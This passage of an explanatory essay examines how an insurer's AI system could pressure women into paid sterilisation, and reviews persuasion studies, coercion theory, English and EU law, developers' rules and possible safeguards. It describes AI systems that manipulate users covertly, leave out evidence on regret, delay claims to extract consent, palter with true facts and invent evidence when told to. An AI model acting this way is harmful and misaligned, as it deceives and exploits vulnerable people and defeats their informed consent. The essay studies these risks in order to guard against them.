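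Health apps have used adaptive rewards on a much smaller scale. Carrot Rewards, a Canadian app that closed in 2019, gave people loyalty points worth a few cents a day for reaching step goals based on their own recent walking. Someone who disliked a goal could ignore it and lose almost nothing. A driver who has a bad day can likewise turn down the next day's bonus, but someone who accepts a reward for being sterilised can't make that choice again.

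### When the payer also gives the advice

In Ambuehl's insect experiment, people who stood to earn more tended to look for encouragement before deciding. An assistant that pays, informs and advises could supply that encouragement without being asked, and the member might mistake it for neutral medical information.

The software can learn which words work in the same way as it learns which payments work. Its rule becomes to choose the payment *r* and message *m* that together maximise

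P(accept, given the person, *r* and *m*) × (*V* − *r*)

Persuasive messages cost the insurer almost nothing, so the software may be able to increase the insurer's expected gain by using them to replace part of the payment. Take the woman with savings, who has a 10% chance of accepting $500. Suppose a warm message about women who are glad they were sterilised raises that to 25%. The insurer's expected gain from offering her $500 is then $375, compared with $250 from offering $1,500 without the message. Unless the message would also raise her chance of accepting $1,500 from 50% to at least 75%, the insurer gains more by sending it with the $500 offer, so she is offered $1,000 less.

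The same process could teach the assistant to leave out the evidence on regret, even if nobody at the insurer tells it to. Members who hear about regret will probably refuse more often, so messages that mention it will score worse, and the software will use them less.

One experiment shows how strongly a chatbot can steer people while appearing to help them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of the e-books in a large catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose one from the catalogue.

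| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide it | 40.7% |

The labels made no statistically clear difference. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective but harder to notice, and only about 15% of people in that group reported any bias. Afterwards, participants could swap their book for $1. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Most of those who had kept their book still wanted it, perhaps because people have little reason to regret choosing a free e-book.

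Advertising can also influence medical advice without any instruction to persuade. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 cases written by doctors. The models had to choose a drug for each patient. When the researchers placed a clearly labelled advertisement for one of the drugs just before the case, the models chose that drug in 47.6% of responses, compared with 35% without the advertisement.

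*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026) reports large differences between companies that the average doesn't show. The advertisement raised the drug's share by more than 20 points in Google's three models and by 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's, but had no clear effect on Anthropic's three most advanced models. These results suggest that the problem isn't inevitable, though the tests used versions from February 2026 and newer models may behave differently.

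Only 29.9% of the models' free-text explanations mentioned the advertisement. But responses favoring the promoted drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% for other responses. A patient could therefore mistake the company's sales points for the model's medical reasoning.

The advertisements mostly shifted the models' choices between acceptable drugs and didn't clearly make them recommend unsuitable ones, though the study didn't test whether patients or doctors would follow the advice. The finding is reassuring about dangerous treatment but less so about contraception, because sterilisation, an implant and a coil can all be medically reasonable for the same woman. A doctor who checked the assistant's answer might find nothing wrong with it, even though it favoured the one option the member can't easily undo.

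### Chatbots in the abortion debate

Campaigners have reasons to influence pregnancy decisions even when they make no money from them. Choose Life Marketing, an American company that works for anti-abortion pregnancy centres, sells them a chatbot called Olive. According to Ensley's *Yikes, An Anti-Abortion AI Chatbot Wants to Talk To "Abortion Minded Women"*, the company advertises Olive as guidance for "abortion minded women searching for answers" and says it "engages like a real person". Olive stores users' contact details, and a centre's staff can take over the conversation. Ensley, who writes for an abortion-rights group, says it is unclear whether users will know they are talking to an AI. She assumes Olive is meant to dissuade women from having abortions, but offers no transcripts or tests of its responses.

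Abortion-rights campaigners also have a chatbot, Charley, which helps people in the United States find ways to get an abortion. A group including the former Planned Parenthood president Cecile Richards launched it in 2023. Texas Right to Life, an anti-abortion organisation, says the abortion-pill campaign Plan C has described working with companies and websites to improve "abortion answers" on general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Texas Right to Life calls this an attempt to promote abortion. Plan C might reply that it is correcting inaccurate medical information. To know who was right, one would have to compare the chatbots' answers before and after.

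No good evidence yet shows how many pregnancy decisions any of these efforts have changed. A woman who knows she is asking a campaign's chatbot for advice can discount the answer, much as she could if she asked a priest or an activist. She can't do that if she thinks she is talking to a neutral clinic, or if a campaign has influenced a chatbot she considers impartial.

Many pregnancy centres also give out nappies and baby clothes, sometimes in return for attending parenting classes. If the same chatbot advised a frightened woman about abortion and arranged those supplies, it would be providing both the advice and the incentive. The supplies could help someone who wanted the baby but couldn't afford one. The offer would be more troubling if the centre told her about the supplies but not about the public benefits she could claim without its help.

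### Who coerces when nobody meant to?

AI advice can favour one option even when nobody has paid for it to do so. In a study led from Osaka Metropolitan University, five models tended to recommend well-known drug brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient (Wanjek, 2026, *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*). *Directional AI Advice* (2026) found that a chatbot discussing diagnostic tests with patients recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics. According to the study, this pattern fits the incentives of developers, who have reason to be careful about drugs, but it may not serve the aims of a health system that has to pay for the tests.

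Software could go from making biased recommendations to coercing people without anyone planning it. Suppose the insurer also lets the software decide when to pay members' claims, and judges it only by how much it saves. The software tries different delays and finds that members who are waiting for money accept a smaller payment for sterilisation. It then starts paying those members late, perhaps without anyone noticing.

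If the assistant told a member that her claim would go through once she agreed to the operation, this would be a threat, just as it would be if a manager had withheld the money. If the assistant never mentioned the claim, there would be no threat for her to respond to, though the $500 offer could still be coercive under Zimmerman's theory.

There are good reasons to say that coercion requires intention. Nozick's conditions begin with a coercer who wants to affect what someone does, and the Belmont Report describes coercion as a threat that one person makes intentionally. Without this requirement, it is hard to separate coercion from bad luck. If a broken server delayed every claim for a month, the member would be just as short of money and might accept the $500 for the same reason, but few people would say the server had coerced her. Calling something coercion also normally means blaming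 someone, and it seems unfair to blame a manager for a plan she never made.

On the other hand, the member's options are the same whether or not anyone planned the delay. If a lack of acceptable options makes her consent invalid when a manager arranges the delay, it is odd to treat her consent as valid when software arranges it. Strictly requiring intention would also mean that an insurer could avoid the charge of coercion by giving its software a broad goal and never checking how the software met it.

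Part of this disagreement disappears if we separate the question of whether her consent is valid from the question of who is to blame. Intention matters a great deal when assigning blame, but much less when deciding whether a surgeon may rely on her signature.

The software kept delaying claims because the delays led members to accept, whereas the broken server's delays had nothing to do with sterilisation. The software's delays served the insurer's purpose, even though no person had planned to use them that way. This is closer to a manager telling her staff to get results without asking how than to an accident.

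Companies that deploy such systems can therefore be held responsible for effects they could have foreseen. The insurer chose the goal, supplied the data and gave the software control over claims. It should have expected that a system rewarded for getting claimants to accept low offers would find the people least able to refuse, just as Indian officials could have expected that quotas would lead health workers to pressure villagers.

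Every employer can foresee that poor applicants will accept lower wages, but that alone doesn't make its job offers coercive. Foreseeability helps to decide who should answer for a wrong once someone has shown that there was one, such as a late claim or an unfair price.

It can also be unclear which company should have foreseen the problem. Jenkins and colleagues argue that people can oversee an AI system effectively only if they have the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. An insurer that bought its software might have the authority to stop the delays, while the vendor holds the records that would reveal them. The vendor might not know that a customer was using its product to price sterilisations. But if either company sees that members with unpaid claims are accepting less and leaves the software running, it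 can no longer claim that nobody chose the pressure.

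## What do current laws and developers' rules forbid?

An insurer that knowingly leaves such software running may deserve blame without having broken any law. Laws on influence mostly forbid threats, lies and abuses of trust, and some newer AI rules also forbid exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Most troubling versions of the insurer's offer could break at least one of these rules, though which one depends on the country.

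### Duress and undue influence

In English law, someone who agreed to a contract under duress can ask a court to set it aside. In the House of Lords case *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), Lord Nicholls explained that duress originally covered only blatant coercion such as violence. The courts of equity, which were separate, then developed the doctrine of undue influence to deal with less obvious ways of getting someone's agreement.

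One of the two main forms of undue influence is open pressure, such as an unlawful threat. This form now overlaps heavily with duress. If the insurer threatened to withdraw health cover the member is entitled to, she could probably have the agreement set aside on either ground.

The other form needs no threat. Typically, one person trusts another to look after their interests, and the trusted person uses that trust to benefit themselves. In an 1881 case, a father in financial trouble got his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance as security for his mortgage debts. The children won, even though there was no direct evidence that he had pressured them.

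They won because of a presumption that courts still use. A person who wants to set a transaction aside normally has to prove undue influence, which is difficult when it happened in private. But she can shift the burden by showing that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, and that the transaction "calls for explanation" because ordinary motives don't readily account for it. A gift of almost everything she owns would call for explanation, while a birthday present to a parent would not. The other party then has to produce evidence that they didn't abuse her trust, and they need a better explanation if the transaction was worse for her.

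In a few relationships, such as doctor and patient or solicitor and client, courts presume that one side had influence over the other, but not that anyone abused it. Otherwise, every patient who agreed to pay a doctor's bill could challenge the agreement. A bank doesn't normally have this kind of influence over a customer, though it occasionally may.

An insurer seems more like a bank than a doctor. But if its assistant has spent weeks answering a member's medical questions, she could argue that she trusted it as she would trust a doctor. Lord Nicholls described influence as something one person has over another, so she would presumably have to argue that the insurer influenced her through the software. English courts have not settled how to treat trust in a chatbot. The second condition is easier to meet, because a deal in which a company pays a customer to become infertile and keeps the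 savings clearly calls for an explanation.

Courts can also set aside an unconscionable bargain, in which someone knowingly exploits another person's serious disadvantage to impose oppressive terms. This could help a member whom the software offered $500 because she was behind on her rent, but it would help much less if someone got a generous price.

### What independent advice can fix

The *Etridge* judgment decided eight appeals, all involving wives who had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' debts or business loans. When the banks tried to take the homes, the wives said their husbands had unduly influenced them. The judges wanted to protect wives without making it impossible for banks to rely on anyone's signature. Their main solution was that, before accepting the wife's signature, the bank should get confirmation that a solicitor has explained the risks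 to her face to face, without her husband in the room.

Lord Bingham thought such precautions would almost eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the deal, and would reduce but not remove the risk that he had coerced her. Lord Nicholls similarly said that a person can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone else's influence. Whether advice freed the person from that influence depends on all the evidence. Mrs Etridge lost her appeal, but four of the other wives won theirs.

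The following year, in *Hammond v Osborn and Another*, the Court of Appeal called independent advice "usually the crucial evidence" for rebutting the presumption. In June 2025, the Supreme Court extended the banks' duty to joint loans that partly pay off one partner's debts, in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank* (Hill, 2025, *Undue Influence*).

The insurer could do the same by paying for the member to see a doctor she chooses who gains nothing from her decision. If the assistant had left out the evidence on regret, the doctor could supply it, but the member would still need money for rent.

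Undue influence can invalidate medical decisions as well as contracts. In *Re T* (1992), a pregnant woman who had been in a car accident refused a blood transfusion after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The Court of Appeal held that her refusal wasn't binding, partly because of her mother's influence, so the doctors had acted lawfully in giving her blood.

That case was about whether doctors could act on a patient's words. Courts usually apply contract law later, and the normal remedy is to undo the deal so that each side gives back what it received. Returning the insurer's $3,000 wouldn't restore the member's fertility.

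### The EU's two bans

The EU's AI Act tries to prevent some of these harms instead of undoing them. Article 5 bans certain uses of AI altogether, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Two of its bans are relevant here:

| | Article 5(1)(a): manipulation | Article 5(1)(b): exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
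| Effect on behaviour | Materially distorts it by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision | Materially distorts it |
| Result | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | The same |

A company breaks either ban only if every condition in the column is met and each leads to the next. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, calls this a high threshold with some highly subjective elements.

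The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the most detailed account of what the conditions mean. The Commission acknowledged in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that the guidelines aren't binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

**Technique.** The European Commission describes deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information. An assistant that left out the evidence on regret might qualify even if everything it said was true, because the Court of Justice has held under consumer law that accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a distorting way. The deception doesn't have to be intentional. The Commission expects some systems to learn manipulative techniques in training because those techniques work,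 as the insurer's software did when it dropped the messages about regret. The guidelines are more lenient about incidental errors, such as facts that a chatbot invents, if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. But that leniency may not extend to systems meant for sensitive subjects such as health.

**Vulnerability.** Poverty, temporary unemployment and excessive debt can each count as a specific economic situation. Loneliness doesn't, because anyone may experience it. A member with serious debts is therefore more likely to be protected than one who has missed a single month's rent. The Commission's examples include an algorithm that shows advertisements for predatory financial products to people in poor postcodes, and an insurer that exploits people's low incomes by charging them more for the same cover. The insurer in the running example pays poorer members less for the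 same operation, which looks similar.

The Commission would treat a company as exploiting poor people if it knew that its system was unlawfully discriminating against them and was likely to cause significant harm, and did nothing to correct it. This could apply to an insurer that noticed its software was offering indebted members less and kept using it unchanged. A system that disadvantages poor people because of accidentally biased data doesn't automatically count as exploiting them.

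**Distorted behaviour.** The ban on manipulation protects a person's ability to make an informed decision, which requires understanding the available options and their risks and benefits. The ban on exploitation doesn't require that this ability be impaired. The Commission's reason is that vulnerable people are already less able to make informed decisions or protect themselves. That makes sense for a small child, but less for someone in debt, who may fully understand sterilisation and still be unable to turn down the money. The wording of the ban could still protect her.

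When a practice affects a group, regulators normally ask how it would influence an average member. If the system tailors its messages to each person, as the insurer's does, they can instead ask how it would influence a particular individual.

The Act doesn't define **significant harm**, but the Commission thinks long-lasting or irreversible harm is typically significant. Sterilisation is usually irreversible, but it isn't a harm to someone who wants it. A regulator would therefore have to show that the insurer's methods were reasonably likely to lead some members to have operations they would regret.

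Under this condition, the Act also permits a good deal of manipulation. One example in the guidelines is a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, which the Commission considers unlikely to cause significant harm.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The two bans have applied since February 2025, and regulators have been able to enforce them since August 2025. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone affected can complain to them. In *Prohibited practices*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the same conditions as the Commission. A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action over a prohibited practice.

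The EU has been more active since then, but on other problems. In August 2026 it made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot on a list of digital services that face tougher safety rules (BNN Bloomberg, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, 2026). *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Act's first enforcement test concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations. Two new bans took effect on 2 December, covering child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people who haven't consented (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Nobody yet knows how a regulator or court would apply the rules on manipulation and exploitation to an offer like the insurer's.

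Companies that make general-purpose AI models have separate duties under the Act. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help them comply. For the most capable models, the code lists harmful manipulation as one of four major risks that developers should assess and reduce. It focuses mainly on strategic manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them, and fine their makers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. These powers could affect the company that built the assistant's underlying model, but a single insurer's payment scheme would probably be too small to count as a major manipulation risk under the code.

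### Consumer and chatbot law in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. The nearest general rule is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

Telling the member that sterilisation is easy to undo would plainly be deceptive. An honest offer is harder to challenge, because she can avoid any injury by saying no. The Federal Trade Commission also has limited power over insurance where states regulate it, so she might have to rely on state law.

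States have started to regulate chatbots, but mostly to address other dangers. California passed two laws in 2025. One requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if users might reasonably think otherwise, and requires their operators to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. It exempts bots that businesses use only for customer service, which may include the insurer's assistant. The other prohibits AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. A Texas law from the same year bans AI systems that intentionally encourage people to harm themselves or others or to commit crimes, but a court probably wouldn't regard an ordinary sterilisation as self-harm.

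State governments are also testing older laws in court. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. The complaints also allege that ChatGPT gave people dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

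If the states win, companies may have to be more careful about medical advice and how safe they claim their products are. That would help a member whose assistant misinformed her about the surgery, but the states aren't suing over honest offers from insurers.

### The developers' own rules

AI companies have their own written rules, which can be stricter than the law. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models in 2025, and that most such measures are still voluntary.

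Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 that describes how it wants its model Claude to behave. Under it, Claude shouldn't influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to their emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

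The insurer's $3,000 offer is an appeal to self-interest, and an accurate one if the insurer intends to pay. The money is relevant to whether the member should take the deal, but not to whether the surgery is safe or whether she will regret it. An assistant that followed the constitution could tell her about the money, but it shouldn't bring it up again whenever she asks about the risks.

OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026 around five values, one of which is human agency. The most basic of the five is faithfulness to human intent. Models should serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI, and should usually treat people's instructions as the clearest evidence of what they value. In the insurer's case, intentions may conflict, because the manager who wrote the assistant's instructions wants more sterilisations and the member wants good advice.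 Editions of the Model Spec from 2025 barred a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts, but the agenda in this case is the insurer's.

Google DeepMind's rule covers what its models are capable of, so it is less useful for judging a single conversation. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company then has to consider extra safeguards. An assistant that persuaded 200 people to have operations they would otherwise have refused would seriously harm some of them, but the total harm would probably be too small to reach this threshold.

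None of these documents does much to restrict the software that sets the payment. That software needn't be a language model, and an insurer could build it without these companies' products.

### An open, truthful and very large offer

The table gives rough predictions of how four versions of the insurer's offer would fare, since no court has decided a case like this one.

| Version of the offer | English contract law | EU AI Act | US consumer law | Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules |
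|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing costs her health cover she is entitled to | Duress or undue influence | Unclear, but EU consumer law bans aggressive practices | Probably unfair | Probably forbidden |
| The assistant leaves out the evidence on regret | Undue influence, if she trusted it | Possibly banned as manipulation | Possibly deceptive | Probably forbidden |
| Software offers her less because she is in debt | Possibly an unconscionable bargain | Possibly banned as exploitation | Unclear | Mostly don't cover pricing software |
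| Everyone gets the same open, truthful and very large offer | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

For the last row, suppose the insurer offers every member $30,000. The assistant explains to one member that the insurer wants to avoid paying for births, gives her the evidence on regret, and tells her to see an independent doctor before she decides. She sees one, then accepts because she is about to be evicted.

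The size of the payment helps the insurer under English law. Someone facing eviction has ordinary motives for wanting $30,000, so the transaction calls for less explanation. The terms would also be hard to call oppressive. The EU's ban on manipulation doesn't apply, because the assistant has been open about its purpose and given her accurate information, which is close to how the Commission describes lawful persuasion.

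The EU's ban on exploitation is the rule most likely to protect her. It doesn't require a lie, severe debt can count as a vulnerability, and the harm may be irreversible. The Commission gives the example of an AI toy that offers children digital prizes and praise for increasingly dangerous challenges, which could be exploitation even if the toy delivered every prize it promised.

But the insurer makes the same offer to everyone and doesn't single out members in debt. The Commission also wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly, and it describes material distortion as involving some coercion, manipulation or deception beyond lawful persuasion. If material distortion only meant changing what people do, every successful discount aimed at poor customers would count. So the offer to everyone would probably be legal. The insurer would run a much greater risk of breaking the law if its software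 sent the $30,000 offer only to members who were about to be evicted, even if everything in the offer was true. It could avoid the AI Act by having a manager choose those members and write to them without using AI.

The flat offer may still subject the member to the insurer's purposes, in Millum and Garnett's sense, but contract law wouldn't address this because its main test is whether her agreement was valid. Research-ethics rules and the limits on government offers don't bind a private insurer, and guidance on AI ethics doesn't make up for their absence. Anokwuru, Nwuzoh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating algorithmic tools in reproductive health* that this guidance is often still too general to govern decisions about reproduction.

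When lawmakers want to stop truthful offers, they usually ban the payment itself. Britain and the United States both make it a crime to buy a kidney for transplant, however well the seller understands the risks and however much the buyer pays. Neither has a general ban on private payments for sterilisation, and Project Prevention has openly made such payments in the United States for almost thirty years. With a ban, the member would not have to prove that anyone coerced or exploited her, but a woman who had already decided to have the operation would lose the chance to receive $30,000.

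## Which safeguards would keep these choices free?

A ban on paying for sterilisation would remove the pressure on the member who is behind on her rent, but it would also deny $3,000 to a woman who already wants the operation. Narrower safeguards leave the offer open and try to fix one thing that makes it dangerous, such as haste, a quota or a biased adviser. Some have been law for decades, but few have been properly tested, and most of the tests involving AI were about beliefs rather than surgery.

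### Thirty days to think

After *Relf v. Weinberger*, the US government tightened its rules on federally funded sterilisations. *Sterilization of a mentally competent individual aged 21 or older*, the current version in the government's online regulations (eCFR), requires the patient to be at least 21 and mentally competent. She must consent between 30 and 180 days before the operation, though the wait can shrink to 72 hours if she gives birth early or needs emergency abdominal surgery.

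The Code of Federal Regulations (2000) also bars staff from obtaining consent during labour or childbirth, when a patient is least able to argue with her doctor. Its *Informed consent requirement* (2000) requires staff to tell her aloud that refusing won't affect her future care or make her lose any federally funded benefits. The surgeon must repeat the promise about benefits shortly before operating and certify having done so, according to eCFR.

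None of this protects the insurer's member, because her insurance is private. If it did, the wait could help her by giving the effect of a persuasive conversation time to fade before the operation. It could also help by making the offer useless for paying Friday's rent, since the insurer pays only after the operation.

Both benefits depend on what the insurer may do during the waiting period. If it paid her when she signed, she would have to repay $3,000 to change her mind. If the assistant sent her a friendly message every morning for 30 days, its influence might not fade. A waiting period would work better if the insurer could neither pay her nor contact her about the operation until the period ended.

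A signed form is weak protection if nobody checks how staff got the signature. *How law legitimized and later recharacterized forced sterilization in Peru* describes a campaign that sterilised at least 314,000 women, most of them Indigenous, poor, rural or unable to read. Peru's ombudsman interviewed 56 women, and 35 said they had signed an authorisation. Two of the 35 had signed after the operation, and another six had signed under pressure or without knowing exactly what the document was.

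### The women who wanted the operation

Many women ask to have their tubes tied straight after giving birth, while they are already in hospital. *Documentation of prenatal contraceptive counseling and fulfillment of permanent contraception* (Viswanathan, Berg and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,013 patients at four US hospitals whose records showed they wanted this. About 42% went home without the operation, and about a third still hadn't had it a year later. Privately insured patients, who don't face Medicaid's 30-day wait, had about 1.6 times the odds of Medicaid patients of having the operation before they went home.

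The wait probably explains some of that gap. *Contraception Use in Patients With Unfulfilled Permanent Postpartum Contraception Requests* (Godcharles, Carney and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which the most common reason for a missed operation was the lack of a valid Medicaid consent form. A woman who first asks in her last month of pregnancy, or who leaves the form at home, can miss the operation. *Neighbourhood socioeconomic position, prenatal care and fulfilment of postpartum permanent contraception* also lists the wait as one plausible reason poorer and minority women are less likely to get the operation they want.

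But it is only one obstacle. In Viswanathan's data, by far the biggest factor was whether a woman had a caesarean, in which case a surgeon was already operating on her. Hospitals also run short of operating rooms, and Medicaid patients differ from privately insured ones in ways that a study of medical records can't fully adjust for.

It is less clear how often a missed operation leads to an unwanted pregnancy. At the Philadelphia hospital that Godcharles and colleagues studied, 7.1% of women who had missed the operation were pregnant again within a year, compared with 6.2% of women who had never asked for it. The first figure represents only five women, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. *Outcomes for Women Denied Postpartum Tubal Ligation During the Initial COVID-19 Surge* cites a study of high-risk patients in which 17% became pregnant within 27 months.

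In *Updated recommendations for updating the federal sterilization consent policy and process* (2023), the Coalition to Expand Contraceptive Access proposed cutting the waiting period for sterilization to 72 hours, lowering the minimum age to 18 and letting a consent form last a year. It argued that the present rules burden only people who rely on public funding and don't guarantee informed consent. Some of the people it consulted worried that changing the form alone would achieve little, or could even increase coercion.

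The government hasn't adopted these changes. In June 2026 the regulations still required a 30-day wait and a minimum age of 21. The Louisiana Department of Health reports that the latest federal consent form is valid until July 2028. Oklahoma Health Care Authority (2025) proposed a smaller change, dropping the form when sterilisation is medically necessary but keeping the 30-day wait for elective operations.

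Neither side knows how many unwanted operations the wait prevents, which is the number that matters most. A woman who changes her mind during the 30 days may not turn up, and nobody records why. CECA wants the government to track regret as well as access after any change to the wait, which would help.

For an offer like the insurer's, a better rule might base the wait on whether the woman is paid, not on her type of insurance. A woman who isn't accepting payment for the operation could have it after 72 hours, while one accepting $3,000 would have to wait a month. This would impose the longer wait where there is a specific reason to worry about pressure, but some women who already wanted the operation would have to choose between the money and having the operation right after giving birth.

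### Taking away the quota

A waiting period does little about an official who will lose a month's pay if people refuse. The Tiahrt Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1998, deals with that problem directly. It sets conditions for the family-planning projects that the United States funds abroad. USAID's *Requirements for Voluntary Family Planning Projects, The Tiahrt Amendment* (2022), from what was then the American aid agency, gives the full text. Its main requirements are:

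- Staff may not work under quotas for births, for the number of people who accept family planning, or for the number who accept a particular method. Projects may still use estimates for budgeting and planning.
- Projects may not pay people to accept family planning, or pay staff for reaching a quota.
- Projects may not deny anyone rights or benefits, including welfare and health care, for refusing.
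- Projects must explain the benefits, risks and known side effects of the chosen method in a way people can understand.

These rules would have outlawed most of what Indian officials did in 1976, apart from the police raids, which were a different kind of crime. The ban on rewarding staff covers a bonus for recruiting 50 women, but its wording doesn't clearly cover a flat fee for each woman, which health workers in Chhattisgarh earned.

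Recorded violations have been rare. By 2008 USAID had reported three in about ten years, according to the USAID Office of Inspector General's *Audit of USAID's Effectiveness in Complying with Tiahrt Voluntary Family Planning Requirements* (2008). In Guatemala, a partner organisation broke the rules on quotas and on paying staff to meet them. In the Philippines, 2 of about 1,500 local government units broke the rule on quotas. The auditors also checked programmes in Bolivia, Ethiopia and Mali and found no violations.

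That is encouraging, but USAID supported family planning in more than 50 countries and its checks were patchy. A low count could mean that projects mostly obeyed the rules, or that the checks missed violations. The inspectors reviewed five routine audits of partner organisations and found that two hadn't tested for compliance with the amendment. Some people running projects in Mali didn't know the amendment's basic requirements. The Guatemala office took nine months to tell Washington about the suspected violations there.

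Strict rules can also discourage honesty. *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care* (Woskie and Roseman, 2025) suggests that organisations may be less candid about coercion if they would lose their American funding by admitting it. Milder consequences for organisations that report their own mistakes might help, but a project that withheld people's rations would deserve to lose its funding.

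The amendment is still in force but now applies to much less funding. The Trump administration has frozen or eliminated most US funding for family planning abroad since early 2025, and USAID no longer exists, according to KFF's *U.S. International Family Planning & Reproductive Health*. The amendment never restricted payments that other governments make with their own money. In India's most recent national family health survey, 56% of sterilised women said they had received a payment, and nearly half of those had received more than the operation cost them. The Indian government calls the money compensation for costs.

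An AI system can work under something very like a quota. If the insurer's software scores higher only when members agree to sterilisation, it will learn to get agreement. A rule written for "program personnel" may not cover a scoring formula, so a modern version would have to forbid companies from training or scoring such systems on how many people accept. The insurer could instead score its assistant on whether members can answer basic questions about the operation afterwards. This is only a proposal, and an insurer that wants more sterilisations wouldn't adopt it voluntarily.

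### Telling the AI to be accurate

Even an assistant with no quota can mislead people. One simple remedy is to instruct it to use only accurate information. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this instruction as part of four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion.

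| Model | Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The standard model's safeguards made little difference. But a short instruction to be accurate cut the promotion of conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds, while arguments against them stayed about as effective. With the instruction, the share of checkable claims that were false when the model argued for a theory fell from 23% to 6%.

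Part of the improvement came from the accurate version failing to promote a theory in about 15% of the conversations in which the researchers had told it to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect.

It managed this with claims that were mostly true. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. A model can pick out suspicious facts and leave out the context that explains them, so a fact-checker checking the conversation line by line might find nothing to correct.

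An accuracy requirement would probably restrain the insurer's assistant even less than it restrained GPT-4o. About 91% of the conspiracy theories were false, so a model that had to stick to the facts soon ran short of arguments for them. But there are plenty of true arguments for sterilisation. The assistant could tell the member that it is among the most reliable forms of contraception, that she would never have to remember a pill, and that many women are glad they had it done. If it didn't add that an implant is about as reliable and that a doctor can remove it, she could end up badly misinformed even though everything the assistant said was true.

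A requirement to mention particular facts, such as the alternatives and the evidence on regret, would deal with omissions better than a general instruction to be accurate. Someone would have to decide which facts to require, and a long list can make the important ones easy to miss.

The company that writes the assistant's instructions can also omit the accuracy rule. A safeguard inside the model is harder to remove, and the fourth experiment suggests that developers can build one. The researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed their instructions and raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Later models may behave differently.

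Corrections also worked well. In the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory then talked to a second AI that rebutted the false claims, and they ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But they heard the correction immediately, before acting on their new belief, and the member would likewise need to hear it before the surgery.

### Warnings during the conversation

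People might resist manipulation better if something pointed it out as it happened. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a chat interface that marks manipulative passages, names the tactic and explains what hidden aim it may serve. They asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. Beliefs shifted 78% less towards that aim among people who saw the warnings than among those who didn't.

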